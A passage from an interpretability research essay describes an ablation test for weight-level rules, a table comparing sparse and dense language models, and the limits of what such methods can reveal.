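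Each rule was tested by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then by removing it only where the rule applied. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover little. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

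| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable rule from 1.5 to 9.6 per cent, but more than four-fifths of the nonzero weights in either sparse model still have no such rule. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

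### What the method can express

A weight without a rule may have no single job, or it may have a job that a short rule about nearby tokens can't describe. The same doubt applies to several of the older cases. Saha and colleagues saw separate parts in their tanh networks only when they looked beyond single neurons, and researchers studying arithmetic have described some neurons differently depending on what they measured.

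A method limits what researchers can find, but the findings can still contradict their expectations. Wang and colleagues did not expect to find opposing and backup heads in GPT-2, and Lindsey and colleagues did not expect Claude to plan its rhymes.

Simon raised a version of this problem in 1962, warning that any important complex systems that lack a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss whatever is not. The table of cases has the same bias, since it consists mostly of systems that analysts managed to take apart at least partly. Nobody knows whether the unexplained computations divide into unfamiliar parts or hardly divide at all.
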